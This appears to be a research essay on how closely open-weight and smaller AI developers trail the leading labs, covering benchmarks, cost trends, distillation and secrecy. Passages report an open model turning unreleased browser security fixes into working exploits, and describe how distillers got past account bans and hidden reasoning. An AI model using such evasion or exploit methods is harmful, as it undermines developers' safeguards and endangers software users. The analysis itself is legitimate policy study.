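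Release schedules can create apparent leads between equally capable developers. Suppose two such labs each improve by 14 points a year and release a model every four months, with their releases staggered by two months. Each new model would score 2.3 points higher than the rival's latest, an apparent lead of two months. An observer who compared only released models would see the lead change hands six times a year.

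The order also depends on the task. Lee found that GPT-6 Astra was ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 overall and set a record in mathematics, but trailed it by three points in software engineering. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, law and biology, and ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first but judged it weak at software engineering. The distances also change quickly. In October, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, which *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) described as the closest Google had been to the frontier since February. Within a month the best score was eight points higher.

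### The distance to open-weight models

Open-weight models are the easiest followers to measure because anyone can test them. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured each major model's lag from the day a publicly available closed model first scored as high to the day the open model's weights were released. The scores came from an index designed by the testing firm Artificial Analysis for comparisons over time. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November. On 3 December it was 93 days behind (about three months). Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind (about six months).

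Kimi's lag grew because an open model falls a day further behind every day until somebody releases a better one. The average lag over a year is therefore higher than the lag on launch day. If a developer launches every model 64 days behind and releases one every four months, its average lag is about 124 days, which is the 64 days at launch plus half of the four months between releases.

The lag on general tests has been fairly steady, though it varied more earlier. Epoch AI estimated it at three months on average in October 2025, and at four months for models released between January and May 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses another Artificial Analysis index, reports that the gap peaked at almost ten months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and fell to between two and three and a half months by mid-2026.

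More specialised tests show longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity in October 2026, and about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, ran cybersecurity tests on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On short, narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from four months earlier. In longer exercises, where a model must work its way through a simulated network, it matched only a model from November 2025, seven months earlier. AISI had found a gap of six to ten months for earlier open models, so the gap in cybersecurity may be shrinking. But CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

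One likely reason for the disagreement is tuning to benchmarks. If a test's questions are public, a developer can train on similar ones, which raises the score more than it raises general ability. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, compare this to teaching to the test. Tuning is much harder when the questions are secret, so *How far behind are open models?* checked for it by comparing about 110 results from eight private and nine public benchmarks. In May 2026, open models were four to six months behind on the public tests and eight to ten months behind on the private ones.

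Private benchmarks may test skills that open models lack, which could also explain the extra four months. But tuning fits the pattern well, and if it is the cause, three months is too short an estimate of the general lag. Tuning would affect leading labs too, since their models also score better on familiar tests, so the comparison suggests only that followers gain more from it.

The choice of tests also matters over longer periods. A benchmark that separated the best models in 2023 no longer does so once every model gets nearly full marks, and a harder one can't measure progress among weak early models. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, therefore divides the history into eras and judges each era's open models by the benchmarks that mattered then.

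### Do developers improve most where they lag?

Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, looked at the whole field, including closed models from smaller developers. They began with a theoretical game in which each developer divides its investment among several abilities, such as mathematics and coding, and profits by beating its rivals in direct comparisons. An extra dollar buys less improvement where a developer is already strong. They proved that every gap between developers shrinks towards zero if these returns eventually fall towards zero and developers keep improving where they trail, in proportion to how far they trail. Developers can still differ along the way, because one that can improve its coding cheaply has reason to keep specialising in it.

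Raman and colleagues used data from LM Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The votes produce ratings, and a model rated 100 points above another wins about 64 percent of their comparisons. The data cover 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026. For the 12 developers with enough releases, Raman and colleagues compared each new model's improvement in each category with the developer's previous distance from its best rival in that category. A gap that was 10 points larger was associated with 4.8 points more improvement. The relationship was positive for 10 of the 12 developers.

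Some of this catching up could be measurement noise, because a model with an unluckily low rating looks far behind and its successor then seems to have improved a great deal. Raman and colleagues checked for this and found that noise alone didn't explain the result. A more important limit is that their estimate allows for each developer's usual rate of improvement in each category, so it shows only that developers recover when they have fallen further behind than usual. A developer could recover every time and still remain 50 points below the leader.

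The ratings are more direct evidence of convergence. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the best model and the tenth best fell by 53 percent, and the gap between the best and the fiftieth fell by 66 percent. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader grew 2.4-fold. Customers also spread out across developers. Raman and colleagues used the Herfindahl–Hirschman index to calculate the effective number of developers in use on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, and found that it rose 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026.

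Two things may exaggerate the narrowing. As more models join a leaderboard, the tenth best moves closer to the best even if no developer catches up, for the same reason that Hanson expected close finishes in crowded races. Voters may also be getting worse at telling good models apart. If two models both answer an everyday question perfectly, people choose between them almost at random and the ratings converge, even if the models would perform very differently on a month-long research project.

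### How a gap can close and widen at once

Whether small developers will eventually draw level is a separate question from whether they are doing so now. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argued that they will, even if the leaders' spending grows exponentially and their own doesn't grow at all. The argument uses loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. With *C* operations of computing power, the lowest achievable loss is roughly

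*L* = 1.7 + 1070 × *C*^(−0.155)

No amount of computing power brings the loss below 1.7, and each further reduction takes more computing power than the last. Suppose two developers each start by spending $1,000. Every year, better chips give both of them 1.4 times as much computing per dollar, and better algorithms make that computing 2.8 times as effective. The "meek" developer keeps spending $1,000, so its effective computing power grows 3.9-fold a year. The other multiplies its spending by 3.57 each year, so its effective computing power grows 14-fold a year.

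The difference in loss starts at zero, peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years, and then shrinks to 0.09 after ten years and 0.01 after twenty. By the tenth year, the big spender pays $336 million for each model, 336,000 times as much as its rival, and its advantage is less than half its peak.

Measured in time, however, the meek developer falls steadily further behind. At these growth rates, it needs 1.93 years to gain as much effective computing power as the big spender gains in one. After ten years it reaches the level that the big spender passed after 5.2, so it is almost five years behind. The lag of real open-weight developers has been roughly stable, so, unlike the meek developer, they must be spending more each year, learning from the leaders, or both.

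Gundlach and colleagues found mixed evidence. Among models that cost about the same to run, the best had been catching up with the best models overall. But when they compared models of the same size, using size as a rough proxy for training cost, the gap seemed constant or growing. They also doubted whether the argument holds for models that learn by trial and error or from data they generate themselves, since these models are no longer approaching a fixed target of human text.

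In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, the same group later found a deeper problem, which is that the conclusion holds only for some measures of performance (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026). They call a measure meek if the difference between two developers eventually vanishes even though one's computing power grows exponentially faster, and mighty if it doesn't. Any measure with a ceiling is meek, because both developers eventually approach the ceiling. A measure without a ceiling is normally meek only if it grows more slowly than log log *C*, and few measures of practical interest grow that slowly.

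A single curve can supply both kinds of measure. Suppose a task consists of many steps, a model fails at each step with probability *ε*, and one failure ruins the task. The longest task that the model completes half the time then has

*n* = ln 0.5 ÷ ln(1 − *ε*) ≈ 0.69 ÷ *ε* steps.

Let the leader's error rate halve every year, and let a follower trace the same curve exactly one year later.

| Year | Success per step, leader and follower | Gap | Longest task, leader and follower | Gap |
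|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% and 80% | 10 points | 6.6 and 3.1 steps | 3.5 steps |
| 2 | 97.5% and 95% | 2.5 points | 27 and 14 steps | 14 steps |
| 4 | 99.4% and 98.8% | 0.6 points | 111 and 55 steps | 55 steps |

The follower stays one year behind throughout, yet it has nearly caught up by one measure and fallen far behind by the other. Fogelson and colleagues found the same split when they extended real trends from GPT-4 onwards for a leader and a slower follower. The gap persisted in the length of tasks that models can complete, but it eventually closed in the success rate for tasks of fixed length.

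A shrinking percentage gap is therefore poor evidence that leads are disappearing. Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that technological leads in AI don't last, citing a fall in the gap between American and Chinese systems from nine to two percent in thirteen months. Abiri is right that followers match each advance within months. But the leaders make further progress in the meantime, and in December 2026 the best Chinese open-weight model was still about three months behind.

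The measure that matters depends on the danger. Some harms require only a fixed level of ability, which trailing labs will eventually reach. Epoch researchers gave the open-weight model GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users. According to Bogaart and colleagues, the model turned the fixes into working attacks on six versions for about $1,000 each, although it was six to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity. But in a direct contest, the stronger side may win however small its lead. Fogelson and colleagues call the rewards of such contests positional, and their framework doesn't cover them.

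### Models that outsiders can't test

Raschka notes that labs may have reached the scores in the comparison earlier, with private models. If so, the public lag needs a correction:

actual lag = public lag + leader's delay before release − follower's delay before release

Labs seldom disclose when a model first reached its final ability, but a few cases suggest a minimum for how long they had it before public release. Epoch dates the publication of OpenAI's o3 to 20 December 2024 and its release to 16 April 2025, a delay of 117 days, though OpenAI may have kept improving the model in between. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and according to *AI #172*, the public first got a model of that class about two months later, in June. Both delays start at the lab's announcement, so they omit any earlier use by its staff. Anthropic's *Introducing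 Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes engineers using the new model before release for software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible, but gives no starting date.

Followers also hold models back, though perhaps for less time. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, recorded that Moonshot began selling access to the model on 23 October, twelve days before it released the weights. If Anthropic had Claude Fable 5.1, the model Kimi matched, for between 60 and 117 days before releasing it, Kimi's lag at launch rises from 64 days to between 64 + 60 − 12 = 112 and 64 + 117 − 12 = 169, or roughly four to five and a half months. This estimate is rough because it rests on two delays that we know only because the labs announced the models early, and Moonshot may have had Kimi for longer than twelve days. When one leading lab is compared with another, their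 delays may largely cancel out.

Some systems are not released to the public. Google DeepMind described its AI co-mathematician in May 2026, but Epoch lists it as unreleased and has no overall score for it. Others are released in a weaker form. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, so tests of Fable in those fields may understate what Anthropic and its approved customers can do with the model. A small project that has released nothing doesn't appear in any of these comparisons, however capable its system is.

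## Do published results make it cheaper to follow, and does secrecy prevent it?

Published results make it far cheaper to reach a capability that someone else already has. They do much less to help followers catch up with the leaders, because the leaders can use the same results and spend more on applying them. Leading labs now publish little about how they build their best models, but secrecy has not reliably stopped others from following. OpenAI kept secret the method behind o1, the first of the reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model and published its training method.

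### What each channel saves

A follower can at least learn from a leader that something works. A lab normally divides its chips and staff among many ideas, most of which fail, and news of a success lets it concentrate on one. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon managed after Roger Bannister showed it was possible. One of its examples is AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team nearly reproduced it within seven months of its release, although DeepMind had made little information public.

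A published method lets other labs skip experiments, which take up most of a leading lab's research computing. In March 2022, for example, DeepMind published a formula relating a model's loss to its size and the amount of text it is trained on. The formula implied that developers had been building models too large for their training text. A model with 15 billion parameters could match GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model of 2020, with about a third of the computing power. Anyone who read the paper, including the leading labs, could save the same share of computing power.

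Published code saves engineering time. Splitting a training run across thousands of chips is hard, and two free programs, Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed, automate much of it. The teams that built several large models in 2021 and 2022 relied on them.

When a model's weights can be downloaded, followers don't have to repeat the training run. They can run the model at once, or train it further for a fraction of the original cost. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) point out in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that a developer can't reverse such a release. Stolen weights would save a thief just as much, and the same paper lists competitors, states and terrorist groups as possible thieves. In both cases, the follower gets a finished model but not the method for making the next one.

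Staff who change employers take with them their knowledge of how models are built, including which experiments failed. By 2023 the leading labs published so little that Pilz and colleagues thought efficiency improvements spread mainly this way. Epoch AI notes that researchers leave OpenAI for smaller companies such as Mistral, but also that others leave universities for the leading labs. A junior research scientist earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and between $100,000 and $200,000 at DeepSeek, so the leaders may well gain more know-how from hiring than they lose.

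### Copying GPT-3

OpenAI described GPT-3 in a paper in May 2020 but kept the weights. Ben Cottier traced what happened next in Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022). DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, after seven months. Outside researchers had to wait 23 months for the weights of an equally good one, OPT-175B, which Meta built as a deliberate copy. These are Cottier's central estimates of what the original and the copy took:

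| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for the final training run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| All computing, including trials | $49 million | $6 million |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
| Duration | 92 days | 78 days |

Meta's copy of GPT-3 cost about an eighth as much as the original, but most of the saving came from better chips. Meta used a newer Nvidia chip that could do up to six times as much work for a similar rental price. OpenAI's paper seems to have spared Meta little trial and error. Meta's total cost was 3.5 times that of its final training run, compared with 4.1 times for OpenAI. The estimates are too rough for that difference to mean much, since GPT-3's total cost could have been anywhere from $15 million to $130 million.

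Cottier also worked out how much a team's skill affects the price. At 2022 list prices, and with chips running constantly at their theoretical top speed, the arithmetic behind GPT-3 would have cost about $0.82 million. The real cost is

cost = $0.82 million × *K* × *D* ÷ *U*

where *K* is total computing divided by the computing in the final run, *D* is the fraction of the list price that the team pays, and *U* is the fraction of the chips' top speed that it achieves. A top lab with its own hardware might manage *K* = 2, *D* = 0.3 and *U* = 0.5, for a cost of about $1 million. Four people with two years' experience between them, renting their chips, might manage 5, 0.63 and 0.3, for a cost of about $8.6 million. Skill makes a fourfold difference here and cheaper hardware another twofold, even though both teams have read the same papers.

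The volunteer group EleutherAI had access to the published papers and free software when it set out to replicate GPT-3, but by late 2022 its largest model had only 20 billion parameters. Cottier found 13 models of GPT-3's class by September 2022 and was 85 percent confident that no university, very small company or independent group had built one alone. He concluded that the cost of computing was the largest barrier to building one.

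Interest in very large language models also mattered. DeepMind was already interested when GPT-3 appeared. Google had at least as many chips but was less interested, and took about 18 months to surpass GPT-3. *Drivers of large language model diffusion* reports that early on, outsiders got the weights of such models mostly through incremental research, in which developers use published ideas to build something similar but not an exact copy. After OPT-175B, they usually got them when one group replicated a model and published the result.

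### DeepSeek's R1 and what its price leaves out

OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024. It said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning, but it didn't publish the method and hid the model's full reasoning from users. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, with its weights and a paper. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and guesses that o1 took ten times as many.

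DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model it later turned into R1, puts the cost of V3's final training run at $5.6 million, based on an assumed rent per chip. Many people took this as the full cost of matching OpenAI, but it leaves out the earlier research, the failed experiments, the salaries and the reinforcement learning that produced R1. If DeepSeek's experiments cost as much relative to the final run as Meta's did in 2022, computing for V3 alone would come to about $20 million.

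In a joint advisory on Chinese AI companies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) call the figure misleading because it also omits the true cost of data that DeepSeek extracted from American models. Their evidence on R1 is weaker than it looks, because the advisory's list of models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3 includes three that came out after R1's release in January 2025: Claude 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. DeepSeek could have used these for later versions, but not for the original R1. GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are also on the list, were available in time.

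DeepSeek was also unusually well prepared to follow. It had published GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that needs less compute, before OpenAI released o1. Once OpenAI had shown that reinforcement learning could produce a strong reasoning model, DeepSeek had a method to try and a capable base model to try it on. A less experienced group would probably have needed longer, even with the same hints.

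### How much does distillation save?

To distil a stronger model, called the teacher, a follower sends it many questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model, the student, to produce similar ones. Nathan Lambert, who works on the open Olmo models, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (2026) that the term used to mean a narrower technique, in which the student learns the probability that the teacher assigns to every possible next word. Companies that sell access to a model don't reveal those probabilities, so followers train on the text instead, preferably including the teacher's reasoning.

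DeepSeek distilled R1 into several smaller models from Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 family, which gives a rare public measurement. MATH consists of competition math problems, and GPQA Diamond consists of four-option multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science.

| Model | Active parameters | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
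| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model keeps most of R1's ability on MATH but does little better than guessing on the science questions. Distillation can therefore save an enormous amount of computing for one narrow skill, but much less for general ability. Epoch AI, which calls the evidence patchy, thinks distillation can cut the computing a follower needs across a broad range of tasks several-fold, but probably not tenfold, which is roughly the gap in computing power between many followers and the leaders.

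The American advisory goes much further and describes distillation as "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' strategy. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The best public evidence for this view is the volume of requests. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported in February that three Chinese labs had exchanged more than 16 million messages with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic told American senators in June about nearly 29 million more from Alibaba. By September, according to the radio station WDEZ, Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, with a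 peak of nearly 3 million a day.

Lambert thinks DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have had a negligible effect on its next model. He estimates that the other two labs, at 10,000 to 25,000 pieces of text per exchange, would have collected 150 to 400 billion pieces, enough to improve the later stages of training meaningfully. The comparable dataset for Olmo 3 had 20 billion. At the same rate, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would yield 1.5 to 3.8 trillion. That is far more than anyone is known to need for this purpose, so many of the exchanges may have been repetitive, or steps in long tasks. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither the agencies nor Anthropic measured how much distillation contributes to China's AI sector as a whole.

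There is a technical reason to doubt that distillation is central to catching up. A model that learns by reinforcement has to make its own attempts at each problem, because another model's attempts can't replace them, and generating those attempts takes most of the computing. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* (2026), argues that distilled answers mainly give a model a good start in an unfamiliar field, and that they matter less as reinforcement learning takes up more of the training. The strongest model is often not the best teacher. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) also calls the effect oversold and predicts that Chinese progress will continue without it.

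The agencies say that Moonshot took significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Lambert says that Fable 5 probably had no effect because it came out too late. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) records one case of distillation from a model of the Fable or Mythos class between December 2025 and August 2026. It remains unclear whether any such data arrived in time for K3.

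Almost everyone in this dispute has something at stake. Anthropic wants tighter controls on chip exports to China and cites distillation as a reason. OpenAI competes with Moonshot, which it accused on 30 September of wide-scale distillation, according to Ruberry (2026) in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*. In the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Chen and Zhang (2026) quote Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who calls the charges an attempt to "kick away the ladder" (*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). Lambert builds open models, although he considers Anthropic's concern fair.

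Distillation also runs from China to the United States. According to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, the American neolab Thinking Machines trained the base of its Inkling model independently but began the next stage of training with text generated by Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5. This was legal, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic forbid competitors to use their models' answers this way. If Moonshot did train on Claude's answers, some of what Claude learned may have reached Thinking Machines through Kimi.

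### The price of a fixed level and the price of the front

Pilz and colleagues describe training as two conversions. Money buys computing operations, at a rate that improves as chips get better, and operations produce performance, at a rate that improves as algorithms get better:

performance = *a*(*h*(money))

Here *h* turns dollars into operations and *a* turns operations into performance. When either improves, a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. The paper calls this the access effect. A given budget also buys higher performance, so the best-funded developer can reach a level that nobody has reached before, which is the performance effect.

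If efficiency triples every year and today's best result costs $100 million, the same result will cost $100 million ÷ 3², or about $11 million, in two years. Suppose the leader also triples its spending each year.

| Year | Cost of matching the best result of year 0 | Cost of the newest result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $100 million |
| 1 | $33 million | $300 million |
| 2 | $11 million | $900 million |
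| 3 | $3.7 million | $2.7 billion |

A follower with a steady budget of $10 million can afford the year 0 result after a little over two years. By then the newest result costs about $1 billion, so the follower has about a hundredth of what it needs to reach the front, down from a tenth at the start.

Both rates are realistic. Pilz and colleagues report that the cost of training a program to recognise images with 93 percent accuracy fell from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, a 3.8-fold drop each year. The company Mosaic said in 2022 that it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the 2020 price, a 3.2-fold drop each year. The cost of training a leading model rose from at least $4.6 million for GPT-3 to a reported $100 million for GPT-4 in 2023, an increase of up to 2.8-fold a year. Using Cottier's higher estimate for GPT-3, the increase is about twofold a year.

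The cost of reaching a fixed level of capability therefore falls quickly, even if the leaders publish nothing, because most developers can buy better chips and followers find their own improvements. When somebody releases the weights of a model at that level, the cost immediately drops to that of running the model.

The cost of reaching the front depends mostly on what the leaders spend. In the example, it would stay at $100 million if the leader stopped raising its budget. Shared improvements would not lower it, because the leader would use them to move the front. Only improvements that help followers but not the leader can reduce it. Distillation is the clearest case, because the leader has no stronger model to copy. If distillation cut the follower's cost to a fifth, matching the newest result in year 2 would take $180 million instead of $900 million. A company with $200 million could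 then afford it, but $10 million would still be far too little.

Epoch AI observes that even a follower who understood a new model on the day of its release would need perhaps three months for a training run, during which the leaders would keep advancing. The exception is a task with a ceiling, where leaders have little room left to improve, such as recognising handwritten digits, which programs could do with over 99 percent accuracy by the early 2000s.

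Pilz and colleagues infer that the largest investors will usually discover new capabilities first, including dangerous ones. They assume that computing power largely determines what a model can do. Their inference, like the concentration index, therefore has little bearing on small projects whose methods need far less computing power.

### Bostrom on openness

When Nick Bostrom published *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* in 2017, researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work. He expected more openness, such as releasing code and publishing ideas promptly, to bring competitors closer together. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, and more of them can work near the frontier.

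Bostrom thought a closer race would make it harder to control an advanced AI. If a developer needs six more months to make a finished system safe, it can take the time with a year's lead, but with a month's lead it would fall behind a less careful rival. The same goes for a safety measure that makes a system run a hundred times slower. In a large enough field, at least one competitor would probably go ahead without such precautions, and each additional competitor makes it harder for all of them to agree. Openness does, however, make it less likely that one small group will monopolise the benefits of AI. Bostrom doubted that a larger number of AIs would keep one another in check, partly because developers who share code might also share its flaws.

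In his analysis, openness can also affect who wins. If algorithms are public, whoever has the most computing power gains influence, which favours rich companies and governments. But if computing power is already plentiful and only one idea is missing, openness favours small groups.

This second effect could be large. Suppose AGI requires five discoveries, and that in some period a large lab has a 50 percent chance of making each one, while a group a tenth of its size has a 5 percent chance. If each must make all five alone, the large lab succeeds with probability 0.5⁵, about 3 percent, and the small group with probability 0.05⁵, about three in ten million. The large lab is 100,000 times as likely to succeed. If other researchers have already published four of the discoveries, each needs to make only the fifth, and the large lab is ten times as likely to succeed.

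Bostrom's argument doesn't imply that secrecy would create comfortable leads. The leading labs publish much less than they did in 2017 but still overtake one another every few weeks or months. They have similar budgets, hire from the same pool of people and sell their models to the public, so each would have close competitors even if they all published nothing.

### Does secrecy hold?

OpenAI published the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but revealed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Google at first let users see the reasoning of its Gemini models but later hid it, a change Lambert attributes to fear of distillation. Meta's chief executive argued for open models in July 2024, but by 2026 the company was reportedly preparing to keep its next generation closed, though it said it would eventually offer open versions. Some followers have moved the other way. Baidu gave up its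 commitment to closed models after R1, citing DeepSeek's success as a reason.

The known cases suggest that hiding a method delays competitors by months. DeepMind surpassed GPT-3 seven months after OpenAI published it. Academics came close to AlphaFold 2 in the same time with much less information about the method, and DeepSeek released a rival to o1 after only four months. The best concealed of these three methods was not the slowest to spread. These cases don't show that secrecy is useless, however. More companies had money, chips and strong base models in 2024 than in 2020, which may explain why DeepSeek took less time. The cases also include only methods that somebody has copied. If a leading lab has kept a valuable technique to itself for three years, outsiders may not know that it exists.

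The way followers use their computing suggests that leading labs do keep some secrets. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) still use much more computing for experiments than for final training runs. If they knew the leaders' recipes in detail, they could skip many of those experiments. Cottier also found that delays in publishing GPT-3 and Gopher probably slowed the spread of GPT-3-like models significantly.

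A model's answers are harder to protect than the method that produced it, because the lab sells them. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, but resellers run networks of accounts and replace each account that Anthropic closes. One network had more than 20,000 accounts and mixed distillation requests with ordinary ones. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Hiding a model's reasoning helps only partly, since DeepSeek prompted Claude to reconstruct the reasoning behind a finished answer. Just Security, a law and policy journal, reports that OpenAI told a U.S. House committee in February that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's restrictions.

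Anthropic announced better detection that month, yet the exchanges it later attributed to Alibaba were more than nine times the total in its February report. Better detection may account for part of that increase. Followers also have methods that don't require large numbers of fake accounts. CyberScoop, a security news site, reports Anthropic's claim that Moonshot and DeepSeek silently forwarded their own customers' requests to Claude. A follower can also buy conversations that other people have had with a model. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers this much harder to stop than direct attacks. The American agencies advise labs to alter their answers subtly when they suspect distillation, but a lab that misjudged a request would give a paying customer a worse answer.

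Cutting off distillation completely would probably slow some followers for a while. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* expects independent labs to suffer most, because large technology companies such as ByteDance and Xiaomi have plenty of their own data. A leading lab could cut off distillation by keeping its best model in-house or offering it only to customers it trusts, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. Lambert doubts that any leading lab will stop selling general access soon, because the business depends on it. A lab with enough money from other sources would face less pressure to sell access. If it stopped, its competitors would have to hire its staff, steal its files or make the discoveries themselves.

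## Do the important ideas come from leading labs or from small groups?

Many of the ideas behind modern AI began in universities or in small teams inside large companies. One researcher checked some of these ideas and found that about half took little hardware to test. Since 2017, though, large labs have usually been the first to make such ideas work at scale, and the most valuable ideas have helped the biggest developers most. In 2026, small groups also began to get important ideas from the leading labs' models.

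### Four ideas and the people behind them

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network called AlexNet in a contest to sort photographs into a thousand categories. Its top five guesses missed the right category 15 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for the runner-up. The basic design was decades old. Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs had used a similar network to read handwritten digits in 1989, and by 2011 a Swiss group was winning smaller image contests by running such networks on graphics cards. The Toronto team scaled the idea up to more than a million photographs, training the network in less than a week on two video-game graphics cards.

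Eight researchers, most of them at Google, developed the transformer in 2017. Its central mechanism, attention, lets a network weigh which other pieces of a text matter for the piece it is working on. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio, all academics, had introduced attention for translation in 2014, and the Google team found that a network could do without most of the older components around it. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates that all the experiments in the Google paper took 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, on one machine with eight chips. A modern chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second could repeat them in 28 hours. OpenAI then scaled up the design for general text, and its GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations in 2020, nearly 8,000 times as many as the Google experiments.

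To train a model on human preferences, a developer asks people which of two outputs is better. A second network learns to predict their choices, and the main model learns to produce outputs that this network rates highly. Academics were training simple agents from human ratings by 2008. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind made comparisons work with deep neural networks, using about 900 to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3 in 2022. People preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter version trained this way to those from the original, which had 175 billion parameters.

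Reasoning models have similarly mixed origins. Early in 2022, Google researchers reported that language models solved more math problems when the prompt contained worked examples. Soon afterwards, a team from Stanford and Google had a free model from EleutherAI write out its reasoning, kept the attempts that reached the right answer, and trained the model on those. In 2024, OpenAI's o1 became the first leading product built on large-scale reinforcement learning of this kind, but outsiders can't tell how much OpenAI's unpublished method draws on the earlier papers.

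AlexNet is the only one of these four ideas that a small group first made to work at scale, and at the time that took two graphics cards. Four famous successes are a small and biased sample, but they fit an argument that the AI researcher Rich Sutton made in 2019. As *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) summarizes it, breakthroughs have come more often from simple methods that can use ever more computing power than from knowledge that researchers build in by hand. A small group can think of a simple method but may not be able to afford the computing power.

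### How much hardware did the ideas need?

Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examined a larger sample of 36 ideas. All of them improve the first stage of training, and Meta or DeepSeek used each one in an open-weight model (Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3) or in a version that model was based on. For each idea, Barnett took the paper that introduced it, added up the operations in its experiments, and worked out how fast the hardware was.

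About half of the 36 ideas needed no more hardware than eight H100s. At $2 per chip-hour, those cost about $140,000 a year, which many university groups can afford. About half of the ideas also needed no more operations than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. Nine needed almost no operations, because they carry out the same mathematics more efficiently and can be checked with a short test. Such a test can still require many chips at once. ZeRO, which spreads one model's training across many chips, used hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s.

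The requirements are rising, however. The number of operations used for ideas that needed substantial experiments grew 2.5-fold a year. Computing per dollar grew only 1.3-fold a year, so the cost nearly doubled annually. If the trend continues, the median idea in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s, which is more than most university groups can get but far less than a well-funded neolab such as Reflection AI has.

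These figures understate what the research cost because they leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale. The sample also omits preference training and reasoning, which belong to later stages, and anything the leading labs have kept secret. An idea that is cheap to test can still come from a large organization, as the transformer came from Google. Barnett's figures therefore show which ideas a small group could have afforded to test, but small groups may have produced far fewer.

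### The ideas that pay off at scale

Counting ideas gives a minor adjustment the same weight as the transformer. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much each idea contributed. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find the source of this gain, Gundlach and colleagues trained small transformers, undid one improvement at a time, and measured how much more computing the model needed. Most improvements reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of two. The changes they tested gave a combined factor of only 7.9, including the switch to the transformer from the LSTM, an older design that reads text one piece at a time.

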